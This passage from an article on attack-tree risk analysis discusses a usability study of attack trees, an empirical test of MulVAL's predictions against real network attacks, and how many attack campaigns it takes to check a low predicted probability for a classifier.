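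The trees in the study had no numbers, and the researchers chose examples without technical terms, so the results do not show whether a manager could estimate a probability or understand a leaf labeled "transfer from a surrogate". An earlier study by Lallie and colleagues found that computer scientists did much better than others with fault trees and attack graphs. Schiele and Gadyatskaya think technical labels in that study may explain the difference.

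### Predictions and real attacks

No published study appears to compare a tree's predicted probability for a machine learning system with what attackers then achieved. The closest test concerns ordinary computer networks. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) used MulVAL to predict which machines attackers could compromise, then compared the predictions with two days of actual attacks.

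The attackers compromised 29 percent of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise. That was more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as possible to compromise. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame errors in the vulnerability scanner that supplied the data and in the way MulVAL interpreted that data. The test covered yes-or-no predictions, so it does not show how accurate a probability would have been.

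Checking a very low predicted probability takes many trials. Testers would need to run about 2,900 complete attack campaigns without a success to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the true probability of a successful attack on the clothing classifier is no higher than Yamaguchi and Aoki's 0.00105. Testing a prediction about which of two defenses works better can take far fewer. If attackers succeed half the time against one defense and a fifth of the time against the other, about 40 campaigns against each would usually reveal the difference.
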